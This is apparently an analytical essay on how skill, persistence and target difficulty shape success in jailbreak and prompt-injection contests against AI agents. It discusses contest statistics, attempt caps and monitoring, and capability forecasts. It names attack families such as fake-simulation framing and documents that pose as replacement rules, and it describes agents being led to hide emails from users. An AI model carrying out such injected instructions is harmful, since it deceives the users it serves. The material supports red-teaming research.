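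Repeated attempts can still help against later models, but the returns may diminish quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated method had 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of them came at the first step. By the third step, further refinement added little. The method may have run out of useful refinements, or the easy requests may have already succeeded.

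### What happened when people kept trying

The research on repeated sampling used programs, but one large published record of human persistence comes from Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Crucible hosts capture-the-flag contests, in which solving a task yields a secret code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these tasks between February 2024 and March 2025.

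In most of the tasks, users had to make a model reveal a secret, repeat a phrase or misuse a tool. These tasks differ from getting dangerous help from a model trained to refuse it. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are also now old. But the platform could check each code automatically, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

Only 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded, yet users solved 48.79 per cent of user-task pairs. Even so, 41.1 per cent of users did not solve any task. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and the most persistent made 37,698.

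The 6,627 pairs averaged about 32 attempts each. With *p* = 1.97 per cent and *n* = 32, the formula predicts that users will solve 47 per cent of pairs, very close to the real figure. This match does not by itself show that the users were about equally skilled and that success depended on how often they tried.

The match is mostly a coincidence. One person made nearly 18 per cent of all attempts, so the average of 32 attempts is typical of few users. The median user made 18 attempts, and the median number of tasks tried was two. That is about nine attempts per task, for which the formula predicts a solve rate of only 16 per cent.

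The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. On the easiest, 28.14 per cent of attempts succeeded, and on the hardest, 0.03 per cent. On the hardest task, 311 people made 55,201 attempts, a quarter of the total, and 14 of those people solved it. Those failures lower the overall success rate per attempt, but they have little bearing on anyone's chances on an ordinary task.

Repeat solves also distort the estimate. The 4,214 successful attempts produced only 3,233 solved pairs, so nearly a quarter of the successes came from people who had already solved the task. Counting only first solves reduces the success rate per attempt to 1.5 per cent and the predicted solve rate to 39 per cent. A proper correction would also remove any attempts people made after their first solve, but the published totals do not separate these out.

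These totals could have come from equally skilled users, or from a few experts who solved almost everything and many beginners who solved only the easiest tasks. To tell which, researchers would have to estimate each user's chance of success while adjusting for the task, much as Ganguli and colleagues did for their crowdworkers.

The 41.1 per cent who solved nothing are also hard to interpret. With a 1.97 per cent chance of success per attempt, someone who stops after 18 attempts has a 70 per cent chance of solving nothing, so many of these people may have had some ability but gave up too early. But users spent a median of 42 minutes on tasks they failed to solve and 22 minutes on tasks they solved. The second figure is shortened because people stop when they succeed, but many of the failures clearly followed a serious effort.

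### Scripts against typing

Crucible's users could type into a chat window or write a program that sent attempts for them. Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions into manual and automated ones by their volume, timing and content. Users who automated at least some of their work on a task solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand. Automation was rare, appearing in 347 of the pairs, or 5.2 per cent. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as a share of users.)

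An automated script made 613 failed attempts to get protected data out of a database through a model before a small misspelling worked on the 614th. A person making one attempt every three minutes would have needed about 31 hours to make that many.

Extra attempts alone could account for the difference in solve rates. According to the formula, raising a solve rate from 47.6 to 69.5 per cent takes less than twice as many attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8.0 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The automated average must be wrong, because 868 sessions of that size would contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated one is about 72, which is still nine times the manual average.

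The researchers identified automation partly by the number of requests. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing people who tried many times with people who tried a few times.

The groups probably differed in skill too. Someone who writes a script to attack a model is likely to know more about models than the average user, and cares enough about the task to make the effort. Users also tended to automate tasks they had struggled to solve by hand. Mulla and colleagues think this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest tasks, but it could also hide some of the benefit overall, since harder tasks have lower solve rates whatever the method. People weren't randomly assigned to use scripts or type by hand, so nobody can tell how much of the 22-point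 difference is due to automation.

All seven authors worked for Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in automated attacks, and they recommend that security teams use more of these attacks. This interest doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but it is a reason to be careful with the "advantage" in the paper's title.

### How limits on attempts bring skill back

A developer who controls access to a model can limit how many attempts each person gets, so that less skilled attackers cannot keep trying until they succeed. If everyone gets only five attempts, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance succeeds about 41 per cent of the time.

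A cap on attempts works best on a model that is already hard to break. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which tested automated attacks with different budgets, found that limiting attempts protected stronger models considerably but made little difference to weaker ones, which were mostly broken early. A rate limit is milder because it only delays attackers. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, which takes four days at 20 attempts a day.

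Monitoring can end an attack altogether if the developer closes the account. Suppose the developer detects each attempt with probability *d*, independently of whether it succeeds, and bans the attacker immediately. An attempt ends the attack if it succeeds, gets detected or both, which happens with probability *p* + *d* − *pd*. The chance that the attacker gets a success before or at the moment of the ban is therefore

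*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) gives one realistic value for *d*. Its monitoring system flagged 81.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts and 95.9 per cent of those that produced harmful answers. The table compares this value with that of a much weaker monitor.

| Chance per attempt | Success before a ban if *d* = 10% | Success before a ban if *d* = 81.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1.2% |
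| 10% | 53% | 12% |

With the strong monitor, an attacker who is ten times as skilled is about ten times as likely to succeed, because almost nobody gets many attempts. A persistent attacker then has to keep opening new accounts. The attacker with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would need 8 accounts for an even chance of success against the weak monitor and 57 against the strong one, so the effort depends largely on how hard the developer makes it to open an account.

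In practice, developers can't ban everyone at the first alarm. The system in *JailbreaksOverTime* also flagged 1 per cent of harmless inputs. If those errors are independent, someone who sends 100 innocent messages has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm. A developer who waits for several alarms, or for a person to review them, bans fewer innocent users but gives attackers more attempts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a monitor that did much worse, catching 12 per cent of successful attacks with a false alarm rate of 15 per cent.

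None of these limits applies to an open model that attackers run on their own computers. For models that developers host, tests with hundreds of attempts may overstate what an attacker can do. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, partly because repeated attempts make detection more likely in real use.

When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of prompt injections rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, so outsiders cannot tell how much repeated attempts would help an attacker.

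## Why a few competitors produce most successful attacks

Open competitions seldom limit attempts tightly, so participants can keep trying for weeks. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, the top 50 of 464 participants made about 88 per cent of all attempts and about 88 per cent of the successful attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But the same figures could mean that a few people simply tried more often.

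### How the Arena worked

Participants wrote prompt injections against AI agents that were working for a user. They could see the user's conversation with the agent and knew which harmful action they had to cause. An attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

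The competition used 41 scenarios and 13 models from 2025. Participants saw the models under invented names, so nobody knew which company's model they were attacking. Gray Swan asked developers that normally add filters to switch them off. Participants could see the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging.

After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Overall, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

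### What equal shares would mean

Suppose the 50 people who made the most attempts were also the 50 with the most successes. In that case, they averaged about 4,780 attempts and 152 successes each, while everyone else averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. In both groups, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded. The top 50 had about 60 times as many successes per person because they made about 60 times as many attempts.

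On that reading, the heavy users were no better per attempt than the people who took part for an hour. They were no better at recognising a success either, because they also made about 88 per cent of the submissions. Effort was also very unequal among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were not selected for skill.

However, the 88 per cent figures come from a chart with separate curves for attempts, submissions and successes, and each curve may rank the participants by its own measure. The 50 people with the most successes may not be the 50 with the most attempts. If they made a share *a* of the attempts and a share *s* of the successes, their success rate divided by everyone else's is

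*s*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *s*)).

The table shows what this gives when *s* is 88 per cent.

| Share of attempts made by the 50 most successful people | Their success rate | Everyone else's success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 4.9 |
| 40% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 11 |

All four rows fit the published figures. With separate rankings, the most successful 50 cannot have made more than 88 per cent of the attempts, so their success rate per attempt was at least as high as everyone else's. They averaged about 150 successes each, so luck would explain little of a large difference in success rate. But the chart cannot show whether there was a large difference or none.

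### Harder targets and repeated successes

Strong players may also have chosen harder targets, in which case their overall success rates would understate their skill. For example, a player with twice the average success rate on both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would succeed in 1 per cent of attempts on Opus and 17 per cent on Gemini. If this player made 86 per cent of their attempts on Opus and the rest on Gemini, their overall success rate would be 3.2 per cent, the same as the contest average.

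Nothing that extreme can have happened among the heaviest users as a group. They made most of the attempts in the contest, so their mix of models must have been close to the overall mix, and only about 12,000 attempts, or 4 per cent, were on Opus. The choice of model could still hide a moderate advantage for the heaviest users if occasional users mostly attacked the easiest models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the average participant tried only about four of the 13. Scenarios also differed in difficulty. Attempts succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, and 2.5 per cent of the time against coding agents.

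A count of successes is also a poor measure of how much someone achieved. There are only 533 combinations of scenario and model, so the 8,648 successes average at least 16 per combination broken. Removing exact duplicates still leaves attacks that someone slightly reworded and sent again. A person with 150 successes may have broken 150 combinations once each or 15 combinations ten times each.

Successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes this as more effort always producing more breaks. The steady rate could mean that individual participants improved but moved on to harder combinations, or that they kept collecting successes on easy ones. On several models, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may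 have found something effective then and reused it.

### Four people behind four families of attack

The best evidence for skill in the Arena comes from who found the attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues converted successful attacks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. The five remaining families of attack needed only small changes to work across scenarios and models.

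| Family | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends the agent is in a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses visual formatting to present new rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the agent a false ethical setting | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless material | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

A different person produced each of the first four families. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios while hundreds of other competitors found nothing as general, which would be surprising if success depended only on persistence. Someone with such a template can also collect successes quickly, so one good idea may account for much of a person's total.

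I would not read too much into the number four, though.

The method groups attacks largely by their wording, so it groups one person's reuses of a template but may leave out someone else's differently worded version of the same idea. The competitors who made the most attempts also had far more chances to find a general attack. If every attempt had been equally likely to produce a new family, the 50 competitors with the most attempts would still have found most of the families. The four families contain only 98 attacks in total, so they alone cannot explain who produced the other successes.

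### A clean sweep in the Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan had run a larger contest, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Some of the 44 target behaviours required hidden instructions, as in the Arena, while for others participants typed to the agent directly. The behaviours ranged from revealing another patient's medical records to explaining, as a finance assistant, why cereal is a soup, so many of them tested whether a model followed its operator's rules rather than whether it refused to give dangerous help.

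Zou and colleagues describe the attackers as expert red-teamers, but anyone could enter, and there was a prize for first-timers who managed a break. The paper doesn't break down attempts or successes by person, but Gray Swan (2025) published the names and scores of the top ten in its summary of the results. Five people tied on 924 unique breaks, and the other five had between 835 and 910. Together the ten, about half a per cent of the participants, had 8,955 breaks, which is at least 14 per cent of all successes.

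The leaders tied at 924, so Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. That score looks like a ceiling, because 924 is 44 times 21. They had probably broken all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. If so, the contest was too easy to show how skilled they were or whether some were better than others.

Gray Swan did not publish how many attempts the leaders made. At the contest's average success rate of about 3.5 per cent, 924 successes would take roughly 26,700 attempts, or about 890 a day for 30 days. That is one every 32 seconds in an eight-hour day. A person might manage this by pasting the same text into one conversation after another, and a script certainly could. But it seems more likely that the leaders succeeded much more often than average, especially as they had to break the hard combinations as well as the easy ones.

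In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft interviewed one of the five about how he worked. Kameron, who competed as Clovis Mint, worked in application security at the games company Blizzard. He reused a general approach from model to model, but it failed on one of the tasks against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet models, even after he spent several hours rewording it. He then started again with a small, harmless test of whether the model would accept his text as coming from the user. Once that worked, he had a successful attack within ten minutes.

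In this account, neither skill nor persistence alone seems to explain Kameron's success. He had an approach that had worked on every model until then, and he knew how to break a problem into smaller tests. He was also willing to lose hours on one model, though he said the lesson was to step back sooner. Croft chose to interview him because he had done well, so the account cannot show how many people with similar habits did poorly.

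Kameron also thought that hidden instructions were much harder to get right than direct attacks. But Zou and colleagues report success rates of 27.1 per cent for hidden instructions and 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. (These are higher than the rates for individual models, so their denominator is probably smaller than the total number of attempts.) Kameron may have been unusual, or the judging may have differed. Weaker players may instead have mostly avoided the tasks with hidden instructions, in which case the success rate would partly reflect the skill of those who chose to attempt them.

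### Individuals and crowds in *The Attacker Moves Second*

A third contest provides a direct comparison between individuals and a program. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to show that 12 published defences were weaker than their developers had claimed. For the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents with prompt injections in 40 challenges, and they beat every challenge.

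For 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare the participants with an automated attack that had up to 800 tries at each. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. But this compares one program with a crowd, and a crowd can succeed in every scenario without anyone in it being very good. If 400 people attempt a scenario and each has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 per cent.

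The results for individuals are less impressive. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues caution that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and say that giving everyone a fixed number of attempts would have produced a more reliable result. Three people are also too few to show how skill varies among 500, especially since these three may have been unusually patient rather than unusually able.

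Nasr and colleagues interpret high activity differently from Dziemian and colleagues. They warn that most attacks in an open contest may come from inexperienced people, or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly, possibly with a script. A heavy user could therefore be an expert working through hard problems or a beginner resubmitting the same attack. If the Arena's top 50 included both, we could learn little about either group from their average success rate.

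Participants in the contest also attacked the same task with and without each defence, and some attacks succeeded more often with the defence in place. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. With a filter from the company Protect AI, the rate rose from 2.9 to 4.8 per cent, and from 12.8 to 32.5 per cent in the version of the model that reasons before answering. The filters alone do not easily explain these increases, because blocking some attacks should not make a model easier to attack. Participants may have reused working attacks from one version of the task on the other, or stronger players may have tried the defended version more often. Either explanation would make success rates in an open contest a poor guide to anyone's skill.

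### Whether the same people keep winning

If the top competitors owe their results to skill rather than luck, they should do well again in the next contest. Correlating each person's rank in one contest with their rank in the next would test this. No published study appears to have done so for jailbreaking or prompt injection, although some organisers should have the records. Gray Swan ran both the Agent Red Teaming challenge and the Arena. Sander Schulhoff, who led the paper on the 2023 HackAPrompt contest, also helped organise the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

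Outsiders would struggle to make the comparison from public leaderboards. Dziemian and colleagues do not name the people behind the Arena's results, and contestants use several names. Wyatt Walls, who came second in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, is also known as LeftHandDraft. Contests also reward different things. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges wanted well-documented failures that several prompts could reproduce, so a winner there might not do well in a race to break as many models as possible.

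There is some evidence that players perform consistently within a single contest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025), by the security company Pangea, describes a month-long game in which players submitted nearly 330,000 prompts to get secret phrases out of a chatbot. The game had three virtual rooms, each with stronger defences than the last. One player, a professional ethical hacker of AI systems, had the top score in all three and was the only person to escape from the third. If rank had been a matter of luck, the same person would have been very unlikely to come first three times.

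Persistence alone does not explain this player's result well, because Pangea gave higher scores for using fewer words and many other players were clearly trying hard. But the rooms were similar, so a method that worked in the first may have helped in the others. The player may also have spent more time on the game than anyone else. The result is good evidence that one person had a lasting advantage, but it doesn't show how common such people are.

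Contest organisers recruit from among the top competitors, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the results were mostly luck. Croft reports that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than 14 winners of its contests to attack models and design new tasks, and the top ten in the Agent Red Teaming challenge won fast-tracked job interviews with Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The organisers may also value people who are willing to work on a dull problem for a month.

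Hiring the winners makes later comparisons harder, because someone who now designs a contest's tasks presumably can't compete in it. New names at the top would therefore not show that the old leaders had lost their advantage. An analysis of returning players would have to exclude these people instead of counting them as having dropped in the rankings.

### Prizes, selection and dropout

Contest prizes encourage the concentration of successful attacks that researchers find in the data. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, 161 people won money, and the top ten took about $53,700 of the $171,800, or 31 per cent. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, first place was worth $8,000 and seventh place $250. A player near the top has a good reason to make another thousand attempts, while someone in 50th place after the first week has almost none.

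Competitors who succeed early see that they have a chance of winning and continue, while those who fail early quit. Even if everyone started with equal skill, the ones with early luck would make more attempts, get more practice and end up with most of the successes. A real difference in skill would produce the same result faster. By the end of the contest, skill, practice and persistence are too closely connected to separate using only each competitor's total successes.

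Dropout also makes it hard to interpret the long tail of participants with few successes. Some may not have known what to do, while others may have been capable but got bored, had a job to go to, or saw that they could not catch up. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest by the bug-bounty company HackerOne in which players formed two clusters instead of a long tail. About a third solved everything, and many solved very little. The distribution of successes depends on the tasks and rules as well as on the participants.

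Scoring rules can lower a strong player's success rate. Nasr and colleagues gave each successful attack 5,000 points minus its length, and paid $200 for the shortest one on each challenge. A player who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep cutting words until the attack stopped working. These failed attempts to shorten a working attack would count against the player's per-attempt success rate.

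The contestants also do not work independently. Gray Swan's Discord server had nearly 7,000 members when Croft wrote about the challenge, and she describes them sharing tactics and teaming up. Some of the successes credited to one person may therefore depend on someone else's idea. Contest records also leave out people who never enter, and they include nearly everyone a threat model might have to consider.

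### What organisers would have to publish

The organisers could settle much of this without releasing a single attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents contests like the Arena as a way to learn what dedicated adversaries can do. To learn how many people could do it, researchers would need a table with a random code for each participant and the following figures:

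- the number of attempts, submissions and successes on each model and scenario, in the order they happened;
- the number of different combinations of model and scenario that the person broke, and the number of attempts before each first success;
- the time spent, and whether the person used a script or an AI model to make attempts;
- the person's experience of jailbreaking, security and machine learning, recorded before the contest began;
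- the same code for the same person in later contests, with a note if the organiser has since hired them.

With the first of these, researchers could estimate skill in much the same way that Ganguli and colleagues did for Anthropic's crowdworkers, and add the effect of practice, which that analysis lacked:

log-odds of success = person*ᵢ* + model*ⱼ* + scenario*ₖ* + *b* × log(1 + earlier attempts).

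The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. The person term measures how well someone does after allowing for the models and scenarios they chose, and *b* measures how much people improve with practice. If the person terms were similar, the heavy users would have succeeded mainly through persistence and practice. If the terms varied widely, Dziemian and colleagues would be right to credit skill.

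Dropout would still be a problem because people who find the tasks hard leave before they improve. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing everyone's first 20 attempts, or by paying a random sample of participants to make a fixed number of attempts on the same scenarios. The second approach would also let them estimate results for people who normally give up early.

The data from Microsoft's prompt injection challenge, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, is public and described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). Gray Swan has been more cautious with the Arena data. It has published 95 attacks that worked on an open model but not on any closed one, and given each developer the attacks on its own models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, receive the full dataset. If that dataset includes participant codes, either institute could check whether the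 50 people with the most attempts were also the 50 with the most successes.

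## How the difficulty of the target changes the value of skill

Skill affects the result only when the target is neither too easy nor too hard to jailbreak. Beginners can succeed against a model that complies with almost any request, and even experts fail against one that resists every known technique. A researcher's choice of target can therefore determine whether skill appears to matter.

### A simple model of skill and difficulty

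People who design exams face the same problem, because a question that everyone answers correctly cannot show who knows more. Their simplest model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, puts people and questions on a single scale. Applied to attackers and targets, it gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty))),

where P is the attacker's chance of success and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. An attacker whose skill equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time. The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

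| Difficulty | Success with skill 0 | Success with skill 2 | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98% | 99.8% | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 | 7.3 |

Skill raises the success rate by the most percentage points on the middle target and by very few on the other two, but the ratio between skilled and unskilled success rates is largest on the hardest target. A developer can use the percentage-point gap to estimate how many of 1,000 users could break a model, and the ratio to estimate how much longer a beginner would need. If P is the chance of success per attempt on the hardest target, a skilled attacker needs 39 attempts for an even chance and an unskilled one needs 280. At three minutes per attempt, the skilled attacker needs about two hours and the unskilled one about 14.

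In the model, the odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal exp(skill − difficulty), so two extra units of skill multiply the odds by *e*², about 7.4, on every target. Researchers can check this prediction.

In the FAR.AI tests, the expert's success rate was about 12 times that of random attacks on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The odds ratios, however, were almost equal, at 50 and 47. The expert may therefore have had the same advantage on both models, and Gemini may have been harder for everyone. Two targets and one expert are too few to confirm this.

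The formula never puts anyone's chance of success at exactly zero, which may be wrong for some targets. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that competitors in the HackAPrompt contest solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody ever solved the tenth, though it may have been possible.

### A contest with one very hard task

Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyse a ten-day capture-the-flag contest that HackerOne ran in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. In nine of the 11 tasks, players had to get protected data out of an AI system, and in the other two they had to make a model misjudge something, such as the priority of a support ticket. In the last task, they had to get past access controls and obtain private performance reviews.

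Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task. Among those 217, 98 per cent solved the introductory task and 34 per cent solved the last one. The 98 per cent is high partly because it leaves out everyone who solved nothing. Among all registrants, 42 per cent solved the introductory task, but the paper does not report how many of the 287 who solved nothing had tried.

The published counts make it possible to compare stronger and weaker players (or teams, since the paper uses the two words interchangeably).

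| | Number | Solved the introductory task | Solved the last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved all ten other tasks | 123 | 123 (100%) | 72 (59%) |
| Did not | 94 | 90 (96%) | 2 (2%) |

The 100 per cent follows from how the groups are defined. The groups could hardly differ on the introductory task, because 96 per cent of the weaker group also solved it, but the last task separated them almost completely. If all 217 had been equally likely to solve the last task, about 34 per cent of each group would have done so.

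In the weaker group, 47 of the 94 players never started the last task. Leaving them out raises the group's success rate only from 2 to 4 per cent, so not trying explains little of the difference between the groups. But the stronger group may have had more free time rather than more skill. Nobody measured the players' expertise, and grouping them by results mixes skill with persistence.

The counts do not support the sharp division of players into two clusters that Hack The Box describes in its summary of the contest. The median player solved ten of the 11 tasks, and those who solved fewer than ten averaged about five. The second-hardest task had 133 solvers and the last had 74. One very hard task after ten manageable ones would leave a large group stuck at ten, even if skill varied smoothly.

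The times to a first solve also look divided, mostly because people joined at different times. Of the 217 people, 68 got their first solve more than a day after the contest started. Measured from when each person first opened a task, the median time was about 19 minutes, and 158 people solved one within an hour.

### The same attackers against seven current models

AI attackers allow a cleaner test because researchers can use the same ones against every target. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used four Gemini models as attackers. Each worked as a group of 16 cooperating agents and attacked seven recent models in 100 scenarios. To succeed, a prompt injection had to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. That action was not necessarily harmful, so the results measure whether a model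 follows hidden instructions, not whether it gives dangerous help.

The table shows how often the least and most capable attackers succeeded within 150 attempts. The last column is the stronger attacker's odds of success divided by the weaker one's.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 5 | 6.3 |
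| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 7 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 14 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 42 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 48 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 13 | – |

The gap between more and less skilled attackers is small on the easy targets, large on those of medium difficulty, and small again on the hardest. Skill makes little difference on the first three models but more than triples the success rate on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so any conclusion about its value depends on which models are tested.

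The simple model fits these results surprisingly well. The stronger attacker's odds of breaking a scenario were six to nine times the weaker one's on every target where the ratio can be calculated, except Kimi K3. These ratios are rough because, on the easiest targets, they depend on a handful of failures. If the stronger attacker had a similar advantage on Gemini 4 Argon, we would expect the weaker one to break about two scenarios in 100. It broke none, which could easily be due to chance.

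Persistence still helped on the hardest target, Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 320 attempts, the strongest attacker's success rate rose from 13 to 34 per cent on that model and from 69 to 94 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Newer attackers were not always much better. Averaged over the seven targets, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58, 58 and 61 per cent of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 77 per cent.

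### A forecast for human attackers

If models keep getting harder to break, human red teamers may eventually have little success against them. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when that might happen, using the difference in general ability between attacker and target. They had AI models attack each other with jailbreaks, not prompt injections, in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. They first retrained the attacking models to remove their refusals, since a model that refused to take part would look like a weak attacker.

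Each attacker tried to get help with 50 harmful requests using up to four published attack methods, with at most 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept the result of each attacker's best method. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law.

Attackers' success rates rose almost linearly with their scores. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score rose towards the best attacker's score of about 62 per cent, and quickly once it passed that score. A smaller test with a second set of harmful requests gave higher success rates but the same pattern.

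Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)),

where *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, as fractions. They then fit

ln(odds of success) = *k* × gap + *b*.

This has the same form as the skill-difficulty model, with exam scores in place of skill and difficulty. The constant *k* sets how much the gap between the scores matters. The constant *b* captures whatever else makes a target easy or hard, including its safety training.

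For the forecast, they took typical values from their fits, *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, and assumed that a human red teamer would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success for the human |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red teaming will lose effectiveness once models surpass human capability.

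### From AI attackers to people

The forecast depends heavily on the attacker's assumed exam score, and no person took the exam or attacked a model in this study. Very few people could score 90 per cent across so many subjects. If the assumed score drops from 90 to 70 per cent, the predicted success rate against a target that scores 90 per cent falls from 30 to 4 per cent. At an assumed score of 50 per cent, it falls to 1 per cent. Knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and law is also probably a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking, since two of the recognised jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had no education beyond high school.

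Exam scores probably predict success better among AI models than they would among people. All the AI attackers received the same instructions for each attack method, so they differed mainly in how well they could carry it out. Human attackers also differ in which methods they know, and in Yu and colleagues' study most of the experts' advantage seemed to come from knowing published jailbreaks. A person with a modest education and a good method could easily do better than a professor who has never tried to jailbreak a model.

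In the capability-gap study, exam scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. However, a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion, and more capable models tend to score higher in every subject, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one ability.

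Kurakin and colleagues instead compared five attackers' success at prompt injection with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of offensive computer security. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the highest score and was also by far the best at prompt injection. The order of the other four is less clear, partly because the paper gives two success rates, 83 and 89 per cent, for one of them against the same target.

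Human attackers can also reuse a weakness they found on one request when they work on the next, whereas the AI attackers in the capability-gap study started afresh each time. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that special training could make a model with a low exam score a strong attacker. Practice could presumably do the same for a person.

Direct comparisons between people and AI attackers give mixed results. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most capable AI attackers performed about as well as experienced human red teamers. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants collectively did better than the automated attack, even though they faced a stricter rule. A human attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's original task and the attacker's, while the automated attack only had to achieve the attacker's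 goal.

The curves also fit the most relevant targets poorly. For most of the open models, the attacker's score explained between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in success rates. For OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest targets in the study, it explained about 30 per cent. The poor fit is partly due to there being less variation to explain when most attackers fail, but it makes forecasts for even stronger models less certain.

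People will probably do worse as targets get harder, but the study does not establish how quickly, or that a target's exam score is what makes it hard.

### Capability or safety training

Dziemian and colleagues compared human attackers' success rates against the 13 models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). Differences in GPQA Diamond scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in success rates between models.

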